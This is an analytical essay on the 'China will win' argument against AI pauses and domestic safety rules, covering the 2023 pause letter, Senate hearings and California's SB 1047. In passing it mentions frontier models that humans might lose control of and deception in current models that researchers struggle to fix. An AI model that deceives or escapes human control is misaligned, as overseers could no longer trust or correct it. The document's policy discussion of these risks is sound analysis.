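# The "China will win" argument against AI pauses and domestic safety regulation

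## What the argument says and what it assumes

The China argument is that Americans should reject a pause or safety rule in the United States because it would let China take the lead in artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023, supporters have used the argument against calls to halt AI development, against state safety laws, and in favor of federal measures to block those laws. The notes to *The AI 'Race'*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention with the researcher Jeffrey Ding and the journalist Karen Hao, give its everyday form: "What about China? We can't let China get ahead."

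The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Developers train them by running vast amounts of data through thousands of specialized chips until the models can write, program and reason about most subjects. Few companies can afford this. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also develop such models. The best-known Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which have made many of their models open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained parameters. According to the Washington think tank Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026.

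People use the argument against different measures. A pause stops or slows the building of new models. It is unilateral if one country or company pauses whatever the others do, and conditional if it takes effect only when named rivals also accept it. The campaign group PauseAI mainly wants a conditional pause, under a treaty that China would have to sign, as the blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Other proposals combine the two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and for their governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states. For Anthropic, that agreement would be conditional, since its American competitors would slow down too, but it would be unilateral toward China unless Beijing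 also joined.

A safety law allows development to continue but imposes duties on developers. According to Alexander's summary, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the biggest developers to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, report dangerous results to the government, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Federal preemption overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Its supporters use the China argument to support a measure rather than oppose one, because they believe the state laws hold American companies back.

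### The argument and its premises

If AI keeps improving until it matches people at most cognitive tasks, a level researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), it could help build its successors, which would be better still at building the next ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this loop might lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and cites writers who think the first state to build it could take over the world. If that is right, a few months' lead could be worth more than almost anything else a government protects. An American law slows American developers but not their Chinese rivals. Lawmakers can add safety rules later, but they may not be able to win back a lead. A country that is comfortably ahead can also slow down at a dangerous moment, while one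 that is level or behind has to choose between caution and keeping up. So even someone who cares mainly about safety has a reason to want the United States ahead.

Many people who worry about AI accept much of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks for a slowdown but rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes such a race, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has also said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

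Taken apart, the argument has four premises:

1. China is close behind the United States.
2. The measure would slow American developers noticeably.
3. Chinese developers would not slow down too.
4. The lead lost matters more than the safety gained.

The argument holds only if all four assumptions are true of the specific measure being proposed. Showing that a year-long halt would be ruinous, for example, is not evidence against a law that requires companies to publish a document.

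How long the United States could pause without losing its lead depends on how far behind China is. If Chinese developers were five years behind, the United States could give up six months with little risk. Kahl and Mitre write in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that the best Chinese models are only months behind, which makes the worry about China catching up reasonable.

A pause slows developers almost by definition, but whether a safety law does is a question of evidence. Alexander guesses that laws like SB 53 add about 1% to the cost of training. Even a pause's net effect is somewhat uncertain. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace that avoided such accidents might lose little time overall.

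The argument assumes that Chinese developers would keep advancing while American developers paused. A conditional pause rules this out by design, because it applies only while China pauses too. Critics of a conditional pause therefore usually argue that Beijing would sign and then cheat, and the dispute is then about whether inspectors could detect the cheating. The assumption seems more plausible under a unilateral pause, though Chinese developers might slow down unintentionally if much of their progress comes from studying American models.

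People disagree most about whether the lead is worth more than the safety, and measuring the gap between the two countries can't settle that. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in racing: the United States might lose anyway, the race might set off a war, and humans might lose control of the AI. If humans do lose control, it hardly matters which country trained the model. Someone who thinks that outcome is remote will easily accept the premise that the lead is worth more, but someone who puts it at one in ten probably won't.

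### What "winning" could mean

Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks in *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei, "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" The question matters because people who use the argument have at least four different victories in mind.

One is having the better models. This is what benchmark scores track, and a pause in training eats straight into it.

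Another kind of lead is wider use. At a conference in September 2025, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, defined winning as getting most of the world onto American chips, models and applications, and said "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, the White House AI czar, as putting the winning share at 80% of the world. A pause on training would leave every existing model on sale, so for a while it would do limited damage to this kind of lead. Rules on the users of AI could do more. Alexander's example is Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which requires any institution that uses AI to make decisions about people to check every year for discrimination. Alexander thinks China expects to trail in models for about a decade and hopes to win by using slightly weaker ones in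 factories, robots and drones. If so, the argument applies to laws like Colorado's and mostly not to laws on frontier developers.

What counts as helping China also depends on what "winning" means. Alexander accuses Sacks of inconsistency for citing competition with China to oppose safety rules while trying to loosen controls on chip exports. Sacks may be consistent by his own definition, since selling chips to China gives American technology more customers. But if winning means having better models, the same sales help a rival catch up.

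On military strength, Kahl and Mitre blame American difficulties on slow procurement, a resistant operational culture and security agencies' lack of early access to new models. They think China's policy of fusing civilian and military technology gives it a structural advantage. A state disclosure law affects none of these factors. A long halt might affect military strength if the armed forces were waiting for abilities that no model yet had. The number of AI workers a country can run matters as well as their quality. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, so even with equally good models it could run about nine times as many AI workers.

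The last meaning is reaching superhuman AI first. The China argument is strongest here, because a short delay might decide the outcome, but it also requires China to be trying to get there first and the winner to gain a lasting advantage. On the first point, Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". On the second, an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations asks what the winner would do with a six-month lead, and one from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Chinese labs will follow closely unless the advantage is decisive at once, much as the United States failed to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Those who believe in a self-improving loop reply that six months inside it could be worth many years of ordinary progress. But progress that fast would also make it hardest to keep control, which strengthens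 the case for caution as well as the case for speed.

### Abiri's three assumptions

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) is the fullest attempt to test the argument on its own terms. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that the national security value of every extra month of speed outweighs any risk that near-term oversight could remove. Abiri accepts the premise of a race for the sake of argument, identifies three assumptions that would have to be true for the sacrifice to be worthwhile, and rejects all three.

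The durable lead assumption is that a period of fast, unregulated development produces a lead that rivals cannot soon close. Its defenders point to the cost of data centers, export controls on chips, and the difficulty of switching platforms. Abiri cites evidence that the gap had nearly closed by early 2025, and attributes this to falling computing costs, open publication, leaks, and researchers who take their know-how to new jobs. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) instead expects a lead in computing power to reinforce itself, because the country with more chips can also run more of the experiments that lead to better methods. It forecast that the gap should widen if chip controls become more effective. Testing that forecast will require later figures than Abiri's.

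The confusingly named low drag assumption is that safety rules take enough time or money to matter in the race, so scrapping them would bring a real gain in speed. Abiri's evidence against it comes largely from other industries. Firms in the British financial regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme, got to market 40% faster than through standard authorization. The median American review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that good regulation can be much quicker than bad regulation, but not that it is quicker than no regulation, which is the comparison a frontier developer would make. Abiri also concedes that rules can hurt, and cites the Dodd-Frank banking law, which raised the industry's costs by over $50 billion a year.

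The net strategic benefit assumption ("net security benefit" in Abiri's list) is that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away. Abiri argues that deregulation fails over every time span: in the short term, because nobody has to label or answer for machine-made disinformation; within a few years, because models could help small groups make biological weapons; and in the long term, because racing developers could deploy AGI that they cannot control. Rapid diffusion of capabilities weakens the case for racing, but it also weakens the case for purely domestic rules, a difficulty Abiri does not fully address. If capabilities spread across borders within months, an American rule keeps a dangerous ability out of American models but may do little about a Chinese open-weight model that has it half a year later.

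Abiri responds to the best arguments for racing to AGI. The first is that democracies must get there first to build in good values. Abiri replies that without strong safeguards the model will leak, as Meta's LLaMA did in 2023, and others will strip out those values. The second is that safety researchers need the most advanced models to experiment on. Abiri replies that researchers with full access still struggle to fix deception in today's models, and that staged release under supervision would give them material to work with. The third, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that advantages in capability compound for the leader while safety discoveries spread to everyone, so a country that slows down falls behind in capability while its rivals share the safety benefits. Abiri points to treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, where early rules stigmatized offensive programs but allowed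 defensive research. This reply is the least convincing of the three, because a country with chemical weapons had no prospect of a lead that compounds.

The three assumptions do not include the claim that Chinese developers will refuse to slow down, which Abiri's opponents tend to consider too obvious to state. In a post that Abiri quotes, Sacks complained that President Biden's AI order had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not."

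### What a delay does to the lead

How much a delay costs depends on where the follower's progress comes from. A Chinese developer that invents everything for itself keeps its full speed while the Americans wait. A fast follower, which advances largely by copying or learning from the leader's results, sooner or later runs short of things to copy. A line of arithmetic covers both cases:

lead after a delay = old lead − delay × (1 − d)

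The old lead is the capability lag, the time between an American model reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it. The delay is how much later American developers reach their next level because of the measure, so a year at half speed is a delay of six months. Any time the measure saves by preventing accidents is subtracted from the delay. The last term, d, is the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader's, from zero to one. If d is zero, each month of delay shortens the lead by a month, and if d is one, the follower slows as much as the leader and the lead stays the same. A result below zero means that China has gone ahead.

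No one can measure d directly, but there are reasons to think it is well above zero. Alexander writes that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or end up stolen. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by distillation or theft. But Kahl and Mitre credit China's gains to its own innovation as well as to stolen work, and the reading list for Your Undivided Attention includes a paper by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli on how hard modern military technology is to imitate. So d may well be lower for weapons than for chatbots. Anyone who claims both that Chinese labs depend on American research and that every month of American delay is a month lost is assuming a higher d in the first claim than in the second.

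The formula is rough. A follower that is several months behind still has several months of released American models to learn from, so a short pause could shorten the lead by nearly as much as if d were zero. The value of d can also change. Parrack's case for pacing is partly that American labs could use the time to secure themselves against spies, which would take away some of what the follower relies on. The formula gives the lead on the day the delay ends, and a country with far more chips might rebuild its lead afterward. Under a conditional pause that both sides kept, the formula would subtract nothing from the lead.

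## The 2023 pause letter and the Senate hearings after it

The first widely signed call for an AI pause came in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the strongest model at the time. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a short open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, dated the letter March 22, and news outlets first reported on it on March 29. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

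The institute addressed its proposal to "all AI labs" without naming a country, though many of the people who objected by citing China treated it as a halt by American labs alone. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if labs did not agree quickly. One signer, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles. However, the pause was not clearly conditional on other labs joining. The institute wanted labs to stop immediately, and did not explain what American labs should do if a Chinese lab carried on.

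The limit would also have restricted only the leading developers. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the institute was addressing only the few developers able to train models beyond GPT-4. Chinese developers had not yet matched GPT-4, so a Chinese lab could have signed, kept its promise and spent the six months catching up. This is a better objection than the usual one, that China would refuse or cheat.

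### Who answered with China

The argument predates the letter. *Regulate or Compete*, an essay on American AI policy, mentions earlier uses of it against privacy rules and against breaking up big technology companies. An executive at Microsoft, a backer of OpenAI, applied it to an AI slowdown weeks before the letter. On February 10, three days after Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing, the journalist Sigal Samuel asked at a press briefing whether the United States should slow down. Samuel reported in Vox's *The case for slowing down AI* (2023) that the executive did not believe "for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down in response, and compared the contest to the Cold War.

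On the day the letter made the news, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a reply by its director, Castro. *The Sky Is Not Falling* urged the United States and its allies to keep advancing AI rather than pause and risk "allowing China to gain an advantage". The rest of the statement does not mention China. It dismisses fears of runaway AI and lists the benefits of using AI sooner. The center's backers included Cisco, eBay and Google, according to *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is 'Dangerous'*, a news story on the website of the think tank ITIF.

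Senator Mike Rounds, the top Republican on the Senate's AI caucus, objected the same day. In Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems*, he opposed a pause unless China was "prepared to show evidence" that it would do the same, and feared a disadvantage of six months to a year. Rounds was objecting to a unilateral pause, so a verifiable halt by all key actors would have partly met his objection. But JD Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio, was inclined to side with Musk and Wozniak because they knew the industry.

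On April 6, Richards (2023) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that it was "safe to assume" undemocratic countries would use a pause to gain a strategic advantage. Richards pointed to China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to Ernie Bot, a new chatbot from the Chinese search company Baidu. The same day, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told the Australian Financial Review that a pause "will simply benefit China", as Fortune (2023) reported. Schmidt wanted guardrails but preferred that companies agree on them among themselves, and in May Fortune quoted him warning against premature government regulation.

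Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm was an early investor in OpenAI, argued in May that China could overtake the United States because it could take more risks and make more mistakes. Prakash (2023) reports in *A top venture capitalist says China's ability to take risks* that Khosla also "80%" suspected that Musk wanted a pause so that he could catch up. Musk was by then working on a rival to ChatGPT. People on both sides of the letter had commercial interests, which are a poor guide to who was right.

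Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, went furthest, in a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words that *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* (Guzman, 2023) covered on June 6. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes its central claim about China: "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". The Decoder's *Will AI save the world* summarizes his remedy, which was for companies to build AI aggressively without government interference. In July, Andreessen was unusually frank about why the argument is useful to the industry, whether or not it is true. He said that officials who seemed to want to damage technology companies would start wanting those companies to succeed once he brought up China, according to *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'* (Mollman, 2023).

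Many critics did not mention China. *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) sorts the first day's objections into five groups, only one of which was about China. The linguist Emily Bender accused the institute of hyping AI. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that a pause would do nothing about existing harms. Andrew Ng, also a computer scientist, thought it would be terrible policy for governments to halt technologies they did not understand.

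### The case for competing

The fullest version of the argument from that time appeared in the newsletter ChinaTalk. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races from indefinite ones. A definite race, such as a marathon, has a finish line, and only the final order counts. An indefinite race has no finish line, and a competitor who falls behind can recover but is in danger until then. Their example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, when either country could answer one new battleship with two. They think AI is an indefinite race and that the United States therefore has to stay ahead all the time.

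Part of their case is economic. If AI can transform an economy, the country that gets it first may grow faster, and the difference in output could widen every year. They also argue that output wins long wars, citing the economic historian Mark Harrison. In their account, German and Japanese forces were better than their opponents early in the Second World War but lost to the volume of Allied production. Much of that came from civilian industry, such as car plants that switched to tanks and aircraft. AI that runs research and logistics in peacetime could switch to military work more easily than a car plant.

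They also worry about timing. The historian Nick Mulder uses the term "temporal claustrophobia" for the now-or-never pressure on leaders who expect their position to get worse. If a pause let China draw level for a while, and Xi Jinping expected the Americans to pull away again afterward, he might see the pause as China's last good chance to take Taiwan. On this reasoning, a pause could be disastrous even if the United States soon recovered its lead.

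This argument is much stronger than the one-line versions, but the history behind it can also be used against it. Prasad and Welch quote Mulder's explanation that Japan saw a window to attack the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought their dependence on America would only increase. By the same logic, if China saw the American lead growing every year, it might decide to act before it was too late, and the essay recommends increasing that lead. It also makes an exception for the case where fears for human survival "become overwhelming". The signers and their critics disagreed about whether the world was getting close to that point.

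### The replies

Robert Wright published a rebuttal, *Fear not the Chinese bots*, in Nonzero in April. He noted that China was itself being cautious, since its new draft rules on generative AI were stricter than anything under discussion in America or Europe. He granted that Beijing might want to control research rather than slow it, but thought central control tended to slow it anyway. He also argued that the United States would lose to China by not pausing if it rushed AI into use and fell into disorder while China waited and watched. That could happen, but it depends on AI badly harming its first adopters, and Wright only sketches how it might, with armies of bots and a wave of unemployment.

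In Samuel's article, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that if the United States would gladly slow down and keeps going only because of China, then China can get a joint slowdown by proposing one. Taken at face value, the "China will win" argument is therefore a reason to talk to Beijing. In Fortune's *The White House's top A.I. official says regulation won't give China advantages* (2023), Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, disputed that rules are a handicap at all and compared them to the brakes on a car.

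The most detailed reply disputed the premise that China was close behind. In the Foreign Affairs article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) argued that headlines hid a large gap. Chinese researchers had told them that their own language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. WuDao 2.0, a Chinese system from 2021, impressed the press with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu launched Ernie Bot with prerecorded examples, and early users found that it struggled with basic math.

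Toner, Xiao and Ding also gave reasons to expect the lag to last. Of the Chinese language models whose chips they could identify, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and three used Chinese ones. Censorship was another handicap. One Chinese chief executive joked that the country's models could not count to ten, because that would mean saying eight and nine, a reference to the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Chinese labs also relied heavily on reworking foreign research, so they would probably slow down if progress elsewhere did. In the formula for a delay, the three were claiming that d, China's dependence on American progress, was well above zero.

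Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that China largely caught up with the United States over four years in which it had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations. The handicaps that Toner, Xiao and Ding described therefore did not keep China years behind. But their main conclusion was that America could regulate AI without falling behind, and China's progress under heavier rules is evidence for that.

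### What six months would have cost

The formula gives a rough price for the pause. It needs the capability lag in early 2023, which nobody had measured at the time. The research group Epoch AI later worked it out from benchmark scores and put the lag, at its widest since 2023, at about 14 months. Toner, Xiao and Ding's lower figure was 24. If the pause had cost American developers the full six months, the lead in months would have been:

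| Lag at the start | Lead afterward if d = 0 | Lead afterward if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 14 − 6 × 1 = 8 | 14 − 6 × 0.5 = 11 |
| 24 months | 24 − 6 × 1 = 18 | 24 − 6 × 0.5 = 21 |

The United States stays ahead in every case. Even if the pause had lost it a full year, the most Rounds feared, a 14-month lead would have shrunk to two months. The column for d = 0 is probably closer to the truth, because GPT-4 was already on sale and Chinese labs could study it. But the institute wanted to stop only the largest training runs, so American labs could have continued other research and might have lost less than six months.

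In its FAQ the institute claimed that six months was "not long enough" for others to catch up, and these figures support that. But the letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months, and the institute also conceded there that the safety measures it wanted would take longer than that to agree on. If the labs had stayed stopped until those measures were ready, the result could have been very different. With d at zero, a pause of 14 months would have used up the whole lead.

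### Why the argument was never tested

The letter had no legal force, and the companies that could have paused did not. Meyer found little response from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google. Prakash reported that Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, would not commit to a pause because he thought it could not work without the government. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Each company had a reason to wait for the others. The institute's fallback was a government moratorium, but no government imposed one.

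The pause never took place, so nobody found out whether Chinese labs would have raced ahead, slowed down for lack of new American work to copy, or joined the pause. China's later gains aren't evidence about the effects of a pause either, because they came while American labs were working at full speed.

### The Senate hearings

Senators discussed the letter within a month, at an Armed Services subcommittee hearing on April 19. Rounds argued that pausing while rivals leaped ahead was the greater risk, and asked three witnesses whether other countries might stop too. All three opposed a pause, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript. Jason Matheny of the think tank RAND thought a verifiable international agreement was "close to impossible". Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells software to the military, asked what would be different after "five months and 29 days" apart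 from ceding the advantage. Josh Lospinoso of the security company Shift5 expected adversaries to continue. The Arms Control Association's *ChatGPT Sparks U.S. Debate Over Military Use of AI* notes that the witnesses included officials of defense contractors that use AI.

The same three witnesses distinguished between a pause and a safety law. Minutes earlier, they had been much friendlier to regulation. Matheny wanted a licensing regime for powerful models, and Sankar said he would welcome a regulatory approach. Matheny also argued that guardrails would help America compete by winning it allies.

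The Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee held a series of hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six of them, covering 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach classified the witnesses by the interest they represented and grouped passages from the hearings by theme. Leach found that industry witnesses repeatedly expressed the beliefs that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve the nation's values and interests. Senators took up these beliefs, the last of which Leach calls AI nationalism.

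The examples of AI nationalism vary. William Dally of Nvidia wanted to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead", which is close to the China argument. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would spread the Communist Party's values and wanted American AI to strengthen democracy. Rijul Gupta, who ran the company DeepMedia, warned against copying China's state-driven regulation because it would harm the public. His point is about what kind of rules to have, and would apply even if China were ten years behind.

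Leach offers representative quotations rather than counts, so the study can't establish how common such appeals were or whether they changed any senator's mind. Leach also overstates industry's dominance by describing the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Only about half of those on the study's own list were from the industry at the time, even counting academics with industry ties. Three of the 21 witnesses, Bengio, Russell and Gary Marcus, had signed the pause letter, and Toner also testified.

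The belief that AI development was inevitable may have done more than nationalism to keep a pause off the agenda. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, acknowledged that experts had called for a pause but did not think it would happen. He compared the industry to a gold rush without law enforcement. Altman made the clearest use of the China argument in the hearings in May 2023. As Toner, Xiao and Ding recount, he warned that regulation could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Industry leaders were asking Washington for regulation at the time, so his warning was about how strict the rules should be.

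## California's SB 1047 in 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill set safety requirements but would not have paused AI development, capped how powerful a model could be, or required developers to get a license. The China argument therefore counts against it only if those requirements would have noticeably slowed American developers or driven people to Chinese models.

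### What the bill required

The final text of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only very expensive models. A new model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and that computing cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned model, meaning a finished model trained further on extra data, counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which rose only with inflation.

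The bill required developers to guard against "critical harms". The main ones were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Harm on that scale also counted if an AI caused it with little human supervision, through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. A harm did not count if it came from information the AI provided that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

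Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against sophisticated hackers, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol set out how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

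Other duties would continue after release. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and a senior officer would sign an annual compliance statement. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model, to the state attorney general. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill would also protect whistleblowers.

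The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages and order a developer to comply.

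The bill imposed no waiting period. A developer whose model passed its tests could release it the same day and file the compliance statement up to 30 days later. A developer whose model did badly on the tests could keep training and evaluating it.

### What the amendments removed

Wiener softened the bill repeatedly, most of all in mid-August. In an early draft from the California Legislature, developers could claim an exemption only if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability. By summer the draft asked for "reasonable assurance" instead, and the August amendments went further:

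| Provision | Summer draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" that a model poses no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board inside an existing agency |
| Compliance statement | Signed under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior officer, with no mention of perjury |
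| Fines for unsafe conduct | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Fine-tuned models | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost | The same, and more than $10 million |

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the abandoned division would have issued guidance and received developers' certifications. Some of the best-known objections to SB 1047 were accurate about the summer draft but not the bill that reached Newsom.

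### The opposition letters

Opponents wrote to Wiener and Newsom throughout August. Many of them worried about American leadership in AI, but few mentioned China.

Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), made the most use of the China argument. In a 14-page letter on August 2, its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up to the most advanced American AI models" and that this made it the worst time to add burdens. His evidence was a New York Times article about the closing gap. Eight pages later, he warned that developers might leave for other states and countries, "including China". None of the letter's seven headed objections is about China. They concern startups, the perjury clause, new liability, California's economy, vague wording, the shutdown duty and open models.

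Ramaswamy cited Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that had moved their headquarters or built major sites outside California, in North Carolina and Texas. A developer's move from San Francisco to Austin would hurt California, but it wouldn't affect America's lead over China. Ramaswamy also argued that developers could avoid the bill's burdens by leaving the state. If he was right, SB 1047 could hardly have slowed the country's AI development.

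OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote on August 21 that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China" (OpenAI 2024). He mentioned America's technological lead repeatedly but named China only once. He also argued that national security is a federal responsibility, that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts, and that engineers and founders might leave California. He therefore used competition with China to support a claim about which government should write the rules. A federal law with the same duties would slow OpenAI just as much, unless the problem is that states' rules conflict, and Kwon did complain of a "patchwork". OpenAI later made the same case with more emphasis on China in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, promising that federal rules would maintain "America's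 edge over the PRC".

The day after Kwon's letter, the US Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom for a veto. Its request did not mention China, even though the Chamber had cited China's plan to lead the world in AI when it argued against the pause letter sixteen months earlier. *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024) argues that the bill was premature, duplicated federal work, and would deter small businesses from using open models. It also expresses concern for "U.S. advancements" in AI, but names no rival who would benefit.

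Eight groups, including Chamber of Progress and the R Street Institute, signed a letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association. They did not mention China either. They cited Europe as a warning, saying its rules had kept it from building a vibrant technology sector. They wanted California to punish people who misuse AI and leave developers alone, and they called the harms in the bill theoretical. Their most practical complaint was that the $100 million test depended on the "average market price" of cloud computing, which nobody could be sure of because big customers negotiate their own prices.

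Two more trade groups, SIIA and CTA, came closer to the China argument. Their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) told Newsom that the bill would weaken national security, make it hard for American innovators to keep their edge, and direct users to "less safe foreign models". It did not name a foreign country or explain why users would switch.

Democrats in Congress made it politically easier for Newsom to veto the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7. Her letter mentions "U.S. competitiveness" once and does not mention China (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She objected that the science of testing AI was too young to legislate on, that the bill favored hypothetical dangers over real ones such as discrimination, and that it would discourage open models. Lofgren and seven other California House members repeated the first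 two objections to Newsom on August 15, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the state assembly and raised China in their closing paragraph. They wrote that the United States was ahead but that its lead was "by no means guaranteed", so California should take care not to damage innovation. This argument took up at most three sentences of a letter mainly about weak evidence, open models and federal authority. They also said the amendments had improved the bill.

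Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, was the most prominent opponent. In *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She cited the work Congress was already doing, Lofgren's objections, and a warning from the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li. She wanted California to lead in AI while protecting consumers and intellectual property.

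### Wiener's replies and the bill's supporters

On August 11, Wiener replied to Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024). He denied that the bill was about "Terminator" scenarios and pointed to officials' warnings about AI-designed pathogens and attacks on power grids. About 30 other AI bills were still before the legislature, including several on deepfakes and discrimination, which Lofgren thought he was neglecting. He would not wait for Congress to act, since it had passed no major technology law in decades apart from the TikTok ban. He had also heard predictions that companies would leave over California's privacy law, and those had been wrong. He did not discuss China, which Lofgren had not yet brought up.

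Senator Wiener was sharper in his reply to OpenAI, remarking that Kwon had not criticized a single provision (*Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). This is a little unfair, because Kwon did object to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols. But Kwon did not name any duty that would delay OpenAI's work, which he needed to do to support an argument about losing a race.

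Wiener also cited endorsements from two former defense officials: Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who had directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense. Their support doesn't prove that the bill was harmless to American power, but opponents who invoked national security could not assume that people who had worked in that field agreed with them. Some AI researchers also supported the bill. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

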